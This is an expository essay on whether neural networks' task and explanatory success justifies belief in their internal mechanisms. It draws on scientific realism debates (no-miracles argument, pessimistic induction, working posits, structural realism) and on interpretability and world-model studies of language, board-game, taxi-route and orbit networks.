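# Does a neural network's success justify belief in its internal mechanisms? Working posits, structural realism and interpretability

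## What does it mean to believe in a network's internal mechanisms?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. Most of the parts in these explanations are not visible in the raw numbers, so researchers have to infer them. They defend the inference by citing the network's success at its task or the explanation's success at predicting what the network will do. Philosophers of science have long argued over a similar inference, from the success of a theory to belief in the atoms, fields or genes that it describes. Those who accept this inference are called scientific realists.

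Anthropic's small language model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) propose that the word "Dallas" activates a group of internal features they labelled "Texas", which combine with features for the notion of a capital to push the model towards "Austin". To test this, they suppressed the Texas features and activated a group labelled "California", which they had found using a parallel sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Accepting their explanation means believing that something inside the model deserves the name "Texas" and that the answer depends on it, which goes beyond believing that the model gets capitals right.

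### Weights, activations and features

A network is a stack of layers, each made of simple units, or neurons. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The units' outputs, called activations, vary with the input. In a language model, the input is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes a list of activations for every token at every layer.

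A researcher can read the exact value of any weight or activation in a neural network, and can change it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that this complete knowledge of the parts has not brought an understanding of the whole. The variables that would provide that understanding, called features, are generally not single neurons or weights. The paper compares features to subatomic particles, which are also unseen entities that researchers must posit and then look for. If the comparison holds, old arguments about particles also apply to features.

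A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network encodes, such as a text being in French or a sentence being about Texas. Networks often encode a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's possible activations. If a layer has 1,000 units, its activations on one token are a list of 1,000 numbers, which we can picture as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of proportions among the units, and the further the point lies along it, the more strongly the feature is present. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" for both the internal pattern and the property it stands for. Philosophers call the pattern the vehicle of a representation and the property its content.

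Early researchers hoped to interpret networks neuron by neuron. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) recounts that many neurons were found to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has neurons. A 1,000-dimensional space can hold only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are almost at right angles. A signal along one of these directions leaks a little into others, but this interference stays small as long as few features are present at a time.

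A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It takes a list of activations *x* and rewrites it as a sum:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction from a large learned dictionary, and each *f* is the strength of that direction on the present input. Almost all the strengths are zero on any one input, because the training procedure penalises both errors in the rewriting and the use of many directions at once. Someone then labels a direction by looking at the texts on which it is active. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses an SAE has already accepted the theoretical assumptions that features are sparse and combine by addition.

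The Dallas features came from a "cross-layer transcoder", a close relative of the SAE, with 30 million features. Lindsey and colleagues trained it to replace the layers that process each token on its own, and kept the original attention layers, which move information between tokens. The transcoder does not exactly reproduce the output of the layers it replaces, so they added error terms, which they cannot interpret, to make up the difference.

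Features that act on one another make up a circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections that, according to the researchers, carries out a particular task. One example is the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Sharkey and colleagues divide the search for such mechanisms into decomposing the network, describing what the components do and validating the descriptions. In the Dallas case, the transcoder decomposed the network, people labeled the features, and researchers validated the labels by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features, for example, weakened the "Texas" features, left those for naming a capital largely unaffected, and led the model to name the capitals of other states.

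### The realism debate in outline

Scientific realism is the view that the success of our best theories is good reason to think them approximately true, including their claims about things we cannot observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* counts proteins and protons as unobservable because we cannot perceive them with the unaided senses. Realists generally trust only mature theories, and many also require that a theory has predicted something new rather than only fitted what its makers already knew.

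The best-known argument for realism is the no-miracles argument. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that science's success would be a miracle under any other philosophy. Our best theories predict events very accurately and let people manipulate nature in intricate ways. Their approximate truth would explain this success, which would be an enormous coincidence if they were far from the truth. Bas van Fraassen, a leading antirealist, answered that the success needs no explaining because scientists discard theories that fail. He argued that the surviving theories are bound to be successful, much as surviving organisms are bound to be well adapted. That may explain why we have successful theories, but it leaves open why a particular theory succeeds.

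A more technical objection is that the argument leaves out base rates. Suppose a medical test never misses a disease but wrongly flags one healthy person in ten. If 10 of 1,000 people have the disease, the test flags all 10 of them and 99 healthy people, so someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of being ill. Similarly, a theory's success shows little about its truth unless we know how common true theories are among the candidates, and nobody has an independent way of knowing that. John Worrall, who defends the argument, replies that the objection works only against a misleading probabilistic version of the argument.

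Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, argued from the history of science. He called a theory successful if it had explained things in a variety of contexts, led to confirmed predictions and had broad scope. His list of successful theories includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humoral theory of medicine, the phlogiston theory of chemistry, the caloric theory of heat and the ethers that physicists once posited to carry light and electromagnetism. As far as we can now judge, the central terms of all these theories refer to nothing. Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory whose terms we still take to refer, there were "half a dozen" whose terms do not. He also pointed out that eighteenth-century atomic chemistry and Alfred Wegener's theory of drifting continents did badly for decades, even though the things they posited do, on a generous reading,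 exist.

The pessimistic induction generalizes from such cases. Many past theories were successful yet false, so success is a poor sign of truth, and today's theories may also turn out to be false. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, Stathis Psillos objects that it is unclear how to count theories, so the ratio of six to one has no firm basis. He also objects that the induction involves treating the evidence for current theories as no better than the evidence for the four humours. Laudan's list still has some force, because a handful of theories that predicted well but were wrong about what exists is enough to show that success can have sources other than truth.

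Many realists now respond by believing only part of a successful theory. In the 1990s, Philip Kitcher and Psillos confined belief to working posits, the assumptions a theory needs to derive its successful predictions. The success of those predictions gives no support to the theory's other assumptions, called idle posits. If the false parts of the caloric theory were idle, their falsity does not count against realism of this kind. The difficulty is picking out the working posits without hindsight. For a network, this approach would mean believing only in the internal parts on which its correct outputs depend.

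Structural realists hold instead that success supports belief in the relations a theory describes, not in the nature of the things related. Henri Poincaré took this position around 1900 because Augustin Fresnel's equations for reflected light had outlived the ether Fresnel believed in, and Worrall revived it in 1989. Critics doubt that knowledge of a thing's nature can be separated from knowledge of its structure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* reports their objection that saying what an electron is already includes saying how it is structured. In the Dallas case, a structuralist would trust the label "Texas" less than the arrangement, in which some internal state depends on the city and the choice of capital depends on that state.

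### Two claims and two kinds of success

A realist can ask whether each thing that a scientific theory posits exists. For a neural network, this becomes two questions, one about world claims and one about mechanism claims. A world claim is that a network's internal states correspond to things or relations in the world, for instance that a certain pattern of activations corresponds to Texas. A mechanism claim is that named internal parts, working in a stated way, produce the network's behaviour, for instance that the model uses that pattern to reach "Austin". In a world claim, the network plays the role that the scientific theory played in the older debate, whereas in a mechanism claim the network is the object under study and the researcher's explanation of it is the theory.

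Either claim can be true while the other is false. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Suppose a researcher finds a part of such a model that responds to these fingers, labels it "fish", and shows that the model stops reporting fish when she removes it. She is right that this part produces the answer but wrong that it corresponds to fish. Now suppose the model also contains a pattern of activations that accurately tracks the shape of the fish's body but has no effect on any later layer. A world claim about this pattern is true, but the claim that it produces the answer is false.

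For this reason, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require more than a match between a pattern of activations and a property before they call the pattern a representation. They use three criteria adapted from an earlier paper by Harding. The pattern must carry information about the property. The network must use that information in its task, so that removing it makes performance drop. Misrepresentation must also be possible, meaning that if a researcher inserts the pattern where the property is absent, the network should treat the input as though the property were there. The unused body-shape pattern meets only the first criterion. The California features meet more of the criteria, since inserting them made the model treat a sentence about Dallas as one about a Californian city.

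Success also comes in two kinds. Task success is how accurately a network performs its own task, especially on new cases. Explanatory success is how accurately an explanation of the network predicts its behaviour, its activations or the effects of changing them. People offer both kinds as evidence for both claims, as the Dallas example can illustrate.

| Evidence | Offered for a world claim | Offered for a mechanism claim |
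|---|---|---|
| **Task success** | The model names the right capitals, so its internal states correspond to facts of geography. | The model names the right capital, so it must first work out the state. |
| **Explanatory success** | The label "Texas" predicts when a feature is active, so the feature corresponds to Texas. | Exchanging "Texas" for "California" yields "Sacramento", as predicted, so the answer passes through these features. |

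The step from right answers to matching internal states is the no-miracles argument applied to AI, which *Explaining AI's successes* (2026) defends in a cautious form. The step from right answers to a particular mechanism is the weakest of the four, because the evidence fits several incompatible accounts equally well (underdetermination). A model that had merely memorised the link between Dallas and Austin would give the same answer as one that first identified Texas as the state. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of both the two-step route and the shortcut operating side by side, which they could not have learned by counting correct answers.

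Explanatory success is better evidence for a mechanism, but how strong that evidence is depends on what the explanation predicts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two standards. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it yields the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that, over a stated range of inputs, the intermediate activations it implies at each layer closely match the network's own. The second standard is stricter, because an explanation can yield the same outputs through steps quite different from the network's.

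Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their diagrams also describe the stand-in model, so each diagram is only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku until an experiment on that model itself supports it.

### Surplus in a theory and in a network

Selective realists need to know what they may leave out. In a theory, the surplus consists of idle posits. To test whether a posit is idle, they drop it and see whether the successful predictions still follow. In a network, the surplus consists of parts that the behaviour does not depend on. The corresponding test is ablation, in which a researcher removes or neutralises a part and sees how the output changes. Parts that the behaviour does depend on are load-bearing. Lindsey and colleagues apply a similar idea when they prune their diagrams of features and links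 that contribute little to the answer.

A claim that a network relies on a part holds only over a stated range of inputs, and sometimes only at one point in the computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break before that line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and added one for "green", repeating the intervention at different tokens. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. A researcher who had tested only other positions would have concluded that the features were unnecessary.

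An explanation of a network is itself a small theory, so it can contain idle posits even when every part of the network it names contributes to the output. The prediction that the model will say "Sacramento" requires that one pattern of activations links the city to the capital and that another pattern can take its place, but not that the first pattern corresponds to everything people mean by "Texas". If the prediction comes true, it supports the claim that the pattern plays this role much more strongly than the claim that it carries the label's full meaning.

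## Does success at a task show that a network represents the world accurately?

In 2024, the philosophers Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel adapted the no-miracles argument to AI. They argued that if an AI system that scientists use for prediction has made many correct predictions about new cases, it probably represents its subject accurately. Their conclusion is a world claim, so it leaves open which parts of the network produce the predictions.

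The three philosophers claim that the AI version of the argument is as good as the original, so anyone who accepts one should accept the other. They do not defend the original itself, and they admit that the comparison could weaken the case for realism, since a reader who finds the AI version absurd has a reason to reject both.

### From true theories to accurate networks

The conclusion of the original argument is that successful theories are approximately true. People can state a theory in sentences, which can be true or false, but a trained network holds only numbers. The 2024 argument therefore uses accurate representation in place of approximate truth. A map, for example, can show the length of the Nile correctly or incorrectly without being true or false itself. If a true sentence is one kind of accurate representation, this change makes the argument more general and keeps its form.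 Accuracy also comes in degrees. A pendulum model that includes friction and a regular push describes a grandfather clock better than a model of a freely swinging weight. The 2024 argument has no threshold for how accurate a representation must be, but most realists set none for approximate truth either.

Another difference is that nobody can point to a theory inside a trained network. The philosophers reply that theories never make predictions on their own. When Urbain Le Verrier predicted the existence of Neptune in 1846 from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, he combined Newton's law of gravitation with observations, estimates of masses, an idealised model of the solar system and the Titius–Bode law, a rule about planetary spacing that works for some planets but is far from true in general. His success supported this combination as a whole. By the same reasoning, a network's success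 supports the overall accuracy of everything it uses to get from inputs to outputs.

This reply creates a problem for interpretability, because if success supports only the whole, it gives little support to the claim that a particular direction in a network's activations represents a particular thing. That direction could be like the Titius–Bode law, which was false even though it was used in the successful prediction of Neptune.

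### The base-rate calculation

The simplest form of the argument is that a successful system is probably accurate, because an accurate system would probably succeed and an inaccurate one would probably fail. Like the simple argument about a single theory, this commits the base-rate fallacy, because it leaves out how common accurate systems are. A realist could assume that accurate systems are common, but that would take for granted what antirealists deny.

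The 2024 argument avoids this by borrowing a method that Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann developed for scientific theories. It adds a number that people can observe, the proportion of all systems in a field that succeed. Let *a* be the success rate of accurate systems, *b* the success rate of inaccurate ones, *s* the overall success rate and *p* the unknown proportion of systems that are accurate. The successes come from both groups, so:

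*s* = *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the missing base rate:

*p* = (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

The chance that a successful system is accurate is then *ap*/*s*. In the philosophers' illustration, *a* is 0.9, *b* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.3, so the base rate *p* is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and *ap*/*s* is 0.225/0.3, or 0.75. Out of 1,000 systems, 250 would be accurate, and 225 of those would succeed, along with 75 of the 750 inaccurate ones. The argument can therefore work even in a field where most attempts fail.

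The result depends heavily on *b*, which nobody has measured. Networks can succeed by using shortcuts, which are patterns that accompany the right answer in the available data, such as a fisherman's fingers in a photograph of a fish. Suppose that shortcuts raise *b* from 0.1 to 0.25 and the other two rates stay the same. Only about 77 of the 1,000 systems would then be accurate. They would account for 69 of the 300 successes, so a successful system would have a 23% chance of being accurate.

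| Success rate of inaccurate systems (*b*) | Proportion of systems that are accurate (*p*) | Chance that a successful system is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The overall success rate, *s*, is also harder to observe than it seems. Researchers discard many poor networks without reporting them, so a survey of the networks scientists use would overestimate *s*. If *s* were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the original values of *a* and *b* would give a 94% chance of accuracy.

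Some evidence suggests that *b* is high for image networks. In a well-known example, an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda led a network to label it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, discusses a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which suggests that such errors can come from patterns that people cannot see but that help to predict the labels of new images, rather than from quirks of the training set, as many researchers had assumed. Networks that the researchers trained only on manipulated images also did well on new, natural ones, and networks did worse on natural images when these patterns were removed. Buckner asks whether the patterns are real properties of the objects or artefacts, like the lens flares in a photograph, which can also help with prediction. If they are artefacts, a network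 can succeed on new cases without representing the objects accurately.

### AlphaFold 2

The philosophers' main example is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In 2020 it entered CASP14, a competition in which programs predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured. Its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the runner-up.

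AlphaFold 2 works in two main stages. The first compares a protein's sequence with those of evolutionarily related proteins and produces two tables of numbers, one with information about the related sequences and the other about the protein's likely shape. The second converts the tables into positions for the backbone and side chains, and refines those positions repeatedly. The philosophers argue that such accurate predictions would be far less likely if the tables systematically misrepresented proteins, for instance by implying distances that no three points in space can have.

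This is plausible, partly because a protein's shape is a much more detailed answer than a label such as "fish" and so harder to get right by a shortcut. However, the designers supplied some of the accuracy by building in geometric constraints, comparison with related proteins and templates from known structures. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, traces almost everything behind the system's success to established principles of machine learning, and notes that physical and geometric information strongly limits its possible outputs. AlphaFold 2's success is therefore weaker evidence about networks whose designers knew less about the subject.

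The argument also does not establish how AlphaFold 2 represents proteins. The argument's supporters think it fairly uncontroversial that the system represents the positions of atoms, which are close to its output. They find it reasonable to suppose that it also encodes statistical laws about how parts of a protein fit together, but they concede that no one can know this because the system is opaque.

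### Does training explain the success?

Van Fraassen's objection that selection is enough to explain success seems even more natural for networks than for theories. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors, so a critic can say that AlphaFold 2 predicts well simply because training removed the settings that predicted badly.

The philosopher Jarrett Leplin replied by comparing successful theories to Wimbledon finalists. Strict qualifying rounds explain why the finalists are all great players, but not why a particular finalist is great. Explaining that has to involve things like her technique and fitness. A player who stayed away for political reasons could be just as good. Similarly, an exact copy of AlphaFold 2 that suddenly appeared on DeepMind's servers would predict protein structures equally well despite having no training history, so the explanation of how it succeeds must lie in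 its present state.

The reply shows that training and accuracy are not competing explanations. But a shortcut is also part of a network's present state, and it would explain the copy's success just as well. Training favours accurate representations only to the extent that they reduce the errors it measures, and it favours a shortcut just as much if the shortcut reduces those errors equally well. The reply therefore gives no reason to think *b* is low.

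### Quasi-representations and GraphCast

Rowbottom later doubted that the 2024 version was as plausible as the original. In the abstract of a talk, *What’s hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, he announced two doubts about the 2024 version and a new version based on what he calls quasi-representation. *Explaining AI’s successes* set out this new version in April 2026.

To represent something, an internal state must be about it, and philosophers disagree over whether a network's states are about anything, a debate that *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) takes up. The new version of the argument avoids this question by concluding only that the network has quasi-representations, which would count as representations if they were about something. Cracks in a rock that happened to match the streets of a town seem to fit this definition, since a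 visitor could find her way by them even though nothing makes them about the town. If a network's success supports the existence of representations, it supports at least the existence of quasi-representations, because a weaker conclusion cannot be less probable than a stronger one that entails it. Selective realists and even antirealists can accept this weaker conclusion.

*Explaining AI's successes* (2026) uses the example of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's global weather forecasting model. AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026) reports that in 2023 GraphCast beat the best operational forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 targets and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. It learned from past weather records, without the equations that traditional forecasts solve. *Explaining AI's successes* considers how quasi-representations might underpin this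 accuracy. One candidate quasi-representation would be a pattern of activations that grows as a storm strengthens and changes as the storm moves, whether or not the pattern is about the storm.

Quasi-representations may be too easy to find. With enough freedom in matching numbers to things, someone could match the activations of almost any large network to the weather, even those of a network that forecasts badly. Success would then be no evidence for quasi-representations, because networks that fail would have them too. *Explaining AI's successes* defends the idea against the charges that it is trivial and underspecified. Any adequate defence has to limit the permissible matches so that some networks lack the relevant quasi-representations. Researchers could do this by fixing a simple way of reading the activations, testing it on new data and checking that the network's output changes when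 they alter those activations. Experiments on networks in simple, fully known worlds take roughly this form.

### Board games

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on written lists of moves, without showing it a board. They then trained a probe, a simpler model that tries to predict a fact from a network's activations. The probe could predict what was on each square, and when the researchers altered the board in the network's activations, the network predicted different moves. Adam Karvonen found similar signs of an internal board in a network trained on chess games. In these cases, the networks that succeeded at predicting moves also represented the board accurately.

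The success itself was poor evidence of this. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of why. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of positions. If success means making legal moves, *b* is close to 1 in this game.

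Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello rely on the board when they are trained on a new task. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 labelled examples, and checked its answers on other sequences of moves, repeating this with 100 sets of labels. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same board, and should often give different answers for different boards. Each of these was scored from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). For treating identical boards alike, a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) trained on Othello scored 0.703, and one with no Othello training scored 0.708. For telling different boards apart, the trained network scored 0.624 and the untrained one 0.843. Networks of four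 other designs improved on the first measure after Othello training, but all four got worse on the second.

The trained networks tended to group together different boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to write out the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one. It had recovered as much of the board as its original task required. This is consistent with Li's result, because an accurate board can be present in a network's activations, and even affect its moves, without the network using it when it is trained for a new task.

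### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues (2024) turned records of New York taxi journeys into sequences, each with a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The real map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained some transformers on the shortest routes, some on slightly varied shortest routes and some on random walks. The networks chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by each network's routes, they found streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. The networks' performance also broke down when the researchers forced detours on them. The researchers concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

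For the network trained on random walks, this conclusion was wrong. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) averaged the network's activations over journeys through each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave them one direction per intersection. On new journeys, these directions identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network uses these directions, they set up 200 scenes in which the taxi was one move from its destination. They subtracted the direction for the taxi's true position and added the direction for another intersection next to the destination, from which the correct move was different. The network made the correct move for the new position in 93% of scenes, compared with 8% when they used directions for random intersections and 0% when they left the activations unchanged.

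The network's map was accurate, but the network sometimes made mistakes because it lost track of its position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a space of 1,600 dimensions, so the directions interfere with one another. Late in a long journey that is still far from its destination, a situation that made up only 0.1% of the training data, the signal for the true position weakens and the signal for another intersection can exceed it. Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by strengthening the correct direction after every move. The proportion of journeys without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the proportion that reached their destination despite detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of detoured journeys still failed, so losing track of position explains only some of the failures on detours.

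The networks trained on shortest routes really did lack an accurate map.

| Training data | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | Street connections recovered | Journeys completed despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Varied shortest routes | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The last two networks in the table both nearly always make legal turns in ordinary use, but only one has an accurate map. They are the same size, so this difference probably comes from the training data. All three networks, even those with poor maps, contain what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pattern that accurately encodes the direction of the destination and steers the choice of turn. Asking whether a network represents Manhattan accurately is therefore too crude, because it may be right about the direction of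 the destination and wrong about the streets.

The test can also mislead, because a failure to plan could look like an incoherent map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) therefore avoided test journeys that needed more planning than those in training when it repeated the taxi experiment with a deeper network.

### Planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them very well. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues based a test on this history. They simulated 10 million sequences of positions from solar systems with up to ten planets and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions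 had an R² above 0.9999 (R² measures how much of the variation in a quantity the predictions capture, and 1 is perfect).

The researchers then trained the same network to predict forces. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the forces in thousands of other solar systems, then used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. For five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One contained the mass of a single body and no distance. A comparison model with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

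In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way the network received positions. The 2025 experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Using a simpler simulation of one planet orbiting a fixed sun, Liu and colleagues supplied plain coordinates instead, added noise during training to make the network more stable, and varied how many past positions it could use.

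| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with 100 past positions also made the better predictions. Liu and colleagues call it Keplerian because it appears to fit an ellipse to the planet's path and continue the curve. Someone who inferred from its better predictions that it had discovered Newton's forces would have picked the wrong network. The Keplerian network's success is still no miracle, because planets in this simulation do move in ellipses. It is accurate about a different aspect of the orbit, which is enough for the task. These figures come from probes, which show what information is present in the network but not whether the network uses it.

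### Which successes count for more?

By the earlier calculation, a good test is one that accurate networks usually pass and inaccurate ones usually fail. Making legal turns is a poor test of whether a network has an accurate map of Manhattan, because networks with and without one make legal turns almost all the time. Detours are a much better test, since of the two networks of equal size, the one with an accurate map completed journeys with detours about 300 times as often as the one without.

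Many realists give extra weight to predictions of something new, and for networks it matters how new the cases are. The solar systems on which the orbit network scored above 0.9999 were absent from its training data, but the researchers had generated them in the same way as the training examples. Success on such cases rules out simple memorisation, but the network could still be relying on many kinds of shortcut. Conditions outside the range of the training data are a harder test. Kawamleh, in *The Epistemic Implications of Machine Learning Methods in Climate Science*, argues that networks that replace the physical components of climate models often fail to generalise because they do not represent the physical processes. On this view, GraphCast's ten-day forecasts are weaker evidence of accurate representation than equally good forecasts for a much warmer climate would be.

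Success at a new task is stronger evidence still, if the task depends on the same facts. The 2025 Othello study also trained networks to judge other facts about the board, such as which player had more discs and whether black had more discs in the top half or the bottom half. Networks that scored higher on the researchers' measures of reliance on the board tended to learn these tasks better. Failure at a new task is harder to interpret. The taxi network that learned from random walks often failed on detours even though it had a faithful map, so a critic cannot simply reverse the no-miracles argument and infer from failure that a network represents the world inaccurately.

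*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough at a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof shows how to reconstruct the model from the agent's choices as it pursues different goals. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* measures how much planning the goals require. The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the assumption of complete observation and extends the result to less general agents.

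If an agent meets these conditions, we can infer from its success that it has an accurate model, without estimating base rates. The taxi networks fall far short of them, since forced detours made them fail on many journeys. The proof uses only the agent's choices, so it shows that the agent contains the information needed to simulate its environment but does not identify any internal state that carries it.

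## How do realists separate the parts of a theory that earned its success from the rest?

Selective realists treat a theory's success as evidence only for the parts that the success depended on. Otherwise, Le Verrier's successful prediction of Neptune would support the Titius–Bode law, which he used to make the prediction and which is false. Selective realists need a way to identify those parts other than checking which ones scientists still accept, because that check doesn't help with a theory that nobody has replaced yet.

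### Working posits and idle wheels

In 1993, Kitcher distinguished working posits from presuppositional posits, which he also called "idle wheels". Working posits are the things scientists refer to in the patterns of reasoning they use to solve problems. Presuppositional posits are things that apparently have to exist for that reasoning to be true, but that scientists don't use in solving the problems. His main example was the ether in Fresnel's wave theory of light. Fresnel thought that light waves needed a medium, but Kitcher held that Fresnel could have made the same predictions without one (Egg quotes the passage in *What Is Kitcher's Real Realist Really a Realist about?*).

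In *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, Psillos (1999) objected that this leaves the main question open. If Fresnel's reasoning can be true only when the ether exists, then any success that supports the reasoning should also support the ether. Kitcher called the ether dispensable because it turned out to be so, which comes close to saying that the idle posits are the ones scientists later abandoned.

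Psillos proposed a stricter test. Suppose that a hypothesis *H*, together with other hypotheses *H′* and background assumptions *A*, entails a successful prediction *P*. Then *H* is essential to the prediction if two conditions hold:

- *H′* and *A* do not entail *P* on their own.
- No other available hypothesis that is consistent with *H′* and *A* could replace *H* and still yield *P*.

The second condition needs a restriction, since anyone can invent a replacement by writing *P* into it. Psillos suggests that a replacement must be independently motivated, explanatory and not ad hoc. He mentions Newton's claim that the centre of mass of the universe is at absolute rest as a part that is probably idle, since it seems to contribute nothing to the success of Newton's physics.

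### Predictions that nobody built in

A theory earns little credit for a fact that its makers built into it. Psillos therefore requires predictions to be use-novel, which means that scientists used no information about the predicted fact when they constructed the theory. The fact itself can already be known. People knew about the tides long before Newton, but he did not use them to construct his theory of gravitation, so its prediction of them counts in its favour. Psillos gives extra weight to predictions of unknown phenomena, because scientists cannot adjust a theory to fit a fact they don't know. Fresnel's theory, for instance, implied that a bright spot would appear at the centre of the shadow of an opaque disc.

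Psillos also gives no credit when scientists adjust a theory only to accommodate a troublesome fact and the adjustment has no further consequences. Newton's treatment of sound is an example. For the second edition of his *Principia*, he calculated a speed of 979 feet per second, but recent measurements had given 1,142. *Laplace and the Speed of Sound* (Finn, 1964) describes how Newton closed the gap. He supposed that the particles of air were a tenth as wide as the distance between them and that sound crossed them instantly, which raised the calculated speed to 1,088. He attributed the remaining difference to water vapour.

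Realists also require a theory to be mature, meaning it belongs to a field with settled background beliefs. These requirements remove several theories from Laudan's list, including the humoral theory of medicine. Psillos accepts that they do not remove the optical ether or the caloric theory of heat.

### Did the speed of sound depend on caloric?

According to the caloric theory, heat is a weightless, indestructible fluid whose particles repel one another. Some of the fluid in a body is free and raises its temperature, while the rest is latent and does not. The theory's best-known success was Pierre-Simon Laplace's correction of Newton's calculation of the speed of sound.

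Newton calculated the speed of sound as √(*p*/*ρ*), where *p* is the air's pressure and *ρ* is its density. For air at 0 °C this gives about 280 metres per second, but the true speed is about 331. Newton had in effect assumed that the air's temperature stays the same as the wave passes. By 1802, Laplace had realised that each compression warms the air and happens too quickly for the heat to escape. The warmed air pushes back harder, so the wave travels faster.

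Finn gives a modern derivation of the correction. When a gas changes slightly in volume (*v*) and pressure, the heat it absorbs is

d*Q* = *X* d*v* + *Y* d*p*

where *X* and *Y* measure how much heat goes with each kind of change. For a gas that obeys *pv* = *RT*, warming it by one degree at constant pressure increases the volume by *R*/*p* and takes an amount of heat *c*ₚ = *XR*/*p*. Warming it by one degree at constant volume increases the pressure by *R*/*v* and takes *c*ᵥ = *YR*/*v*. In a sound wave no heat enters or leaves, so d*Q* is zero. Substituting for *X* and *Y* gives

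−*v* (d*p*/d*v*) = (*c*ₚ/*c*ᵥ) *p*

The left side is the stiffness of the air, which Newton took to be just *p*. His speed must therefore be multiplied by the square root of *c*ₚ/*c*ᵥ. For air, *c*ₚ/*c*ᵥ is about 1.4, and 280 × √1.4 is about 331.

Someone who thinks heat is a fluid and someone who thinks it is a form of energy can both accept every line of this derivation, so the fluid is idle by Psillos's test. He adds that the laws behind the caloric theory's successes did not depend on heat being a fluid.

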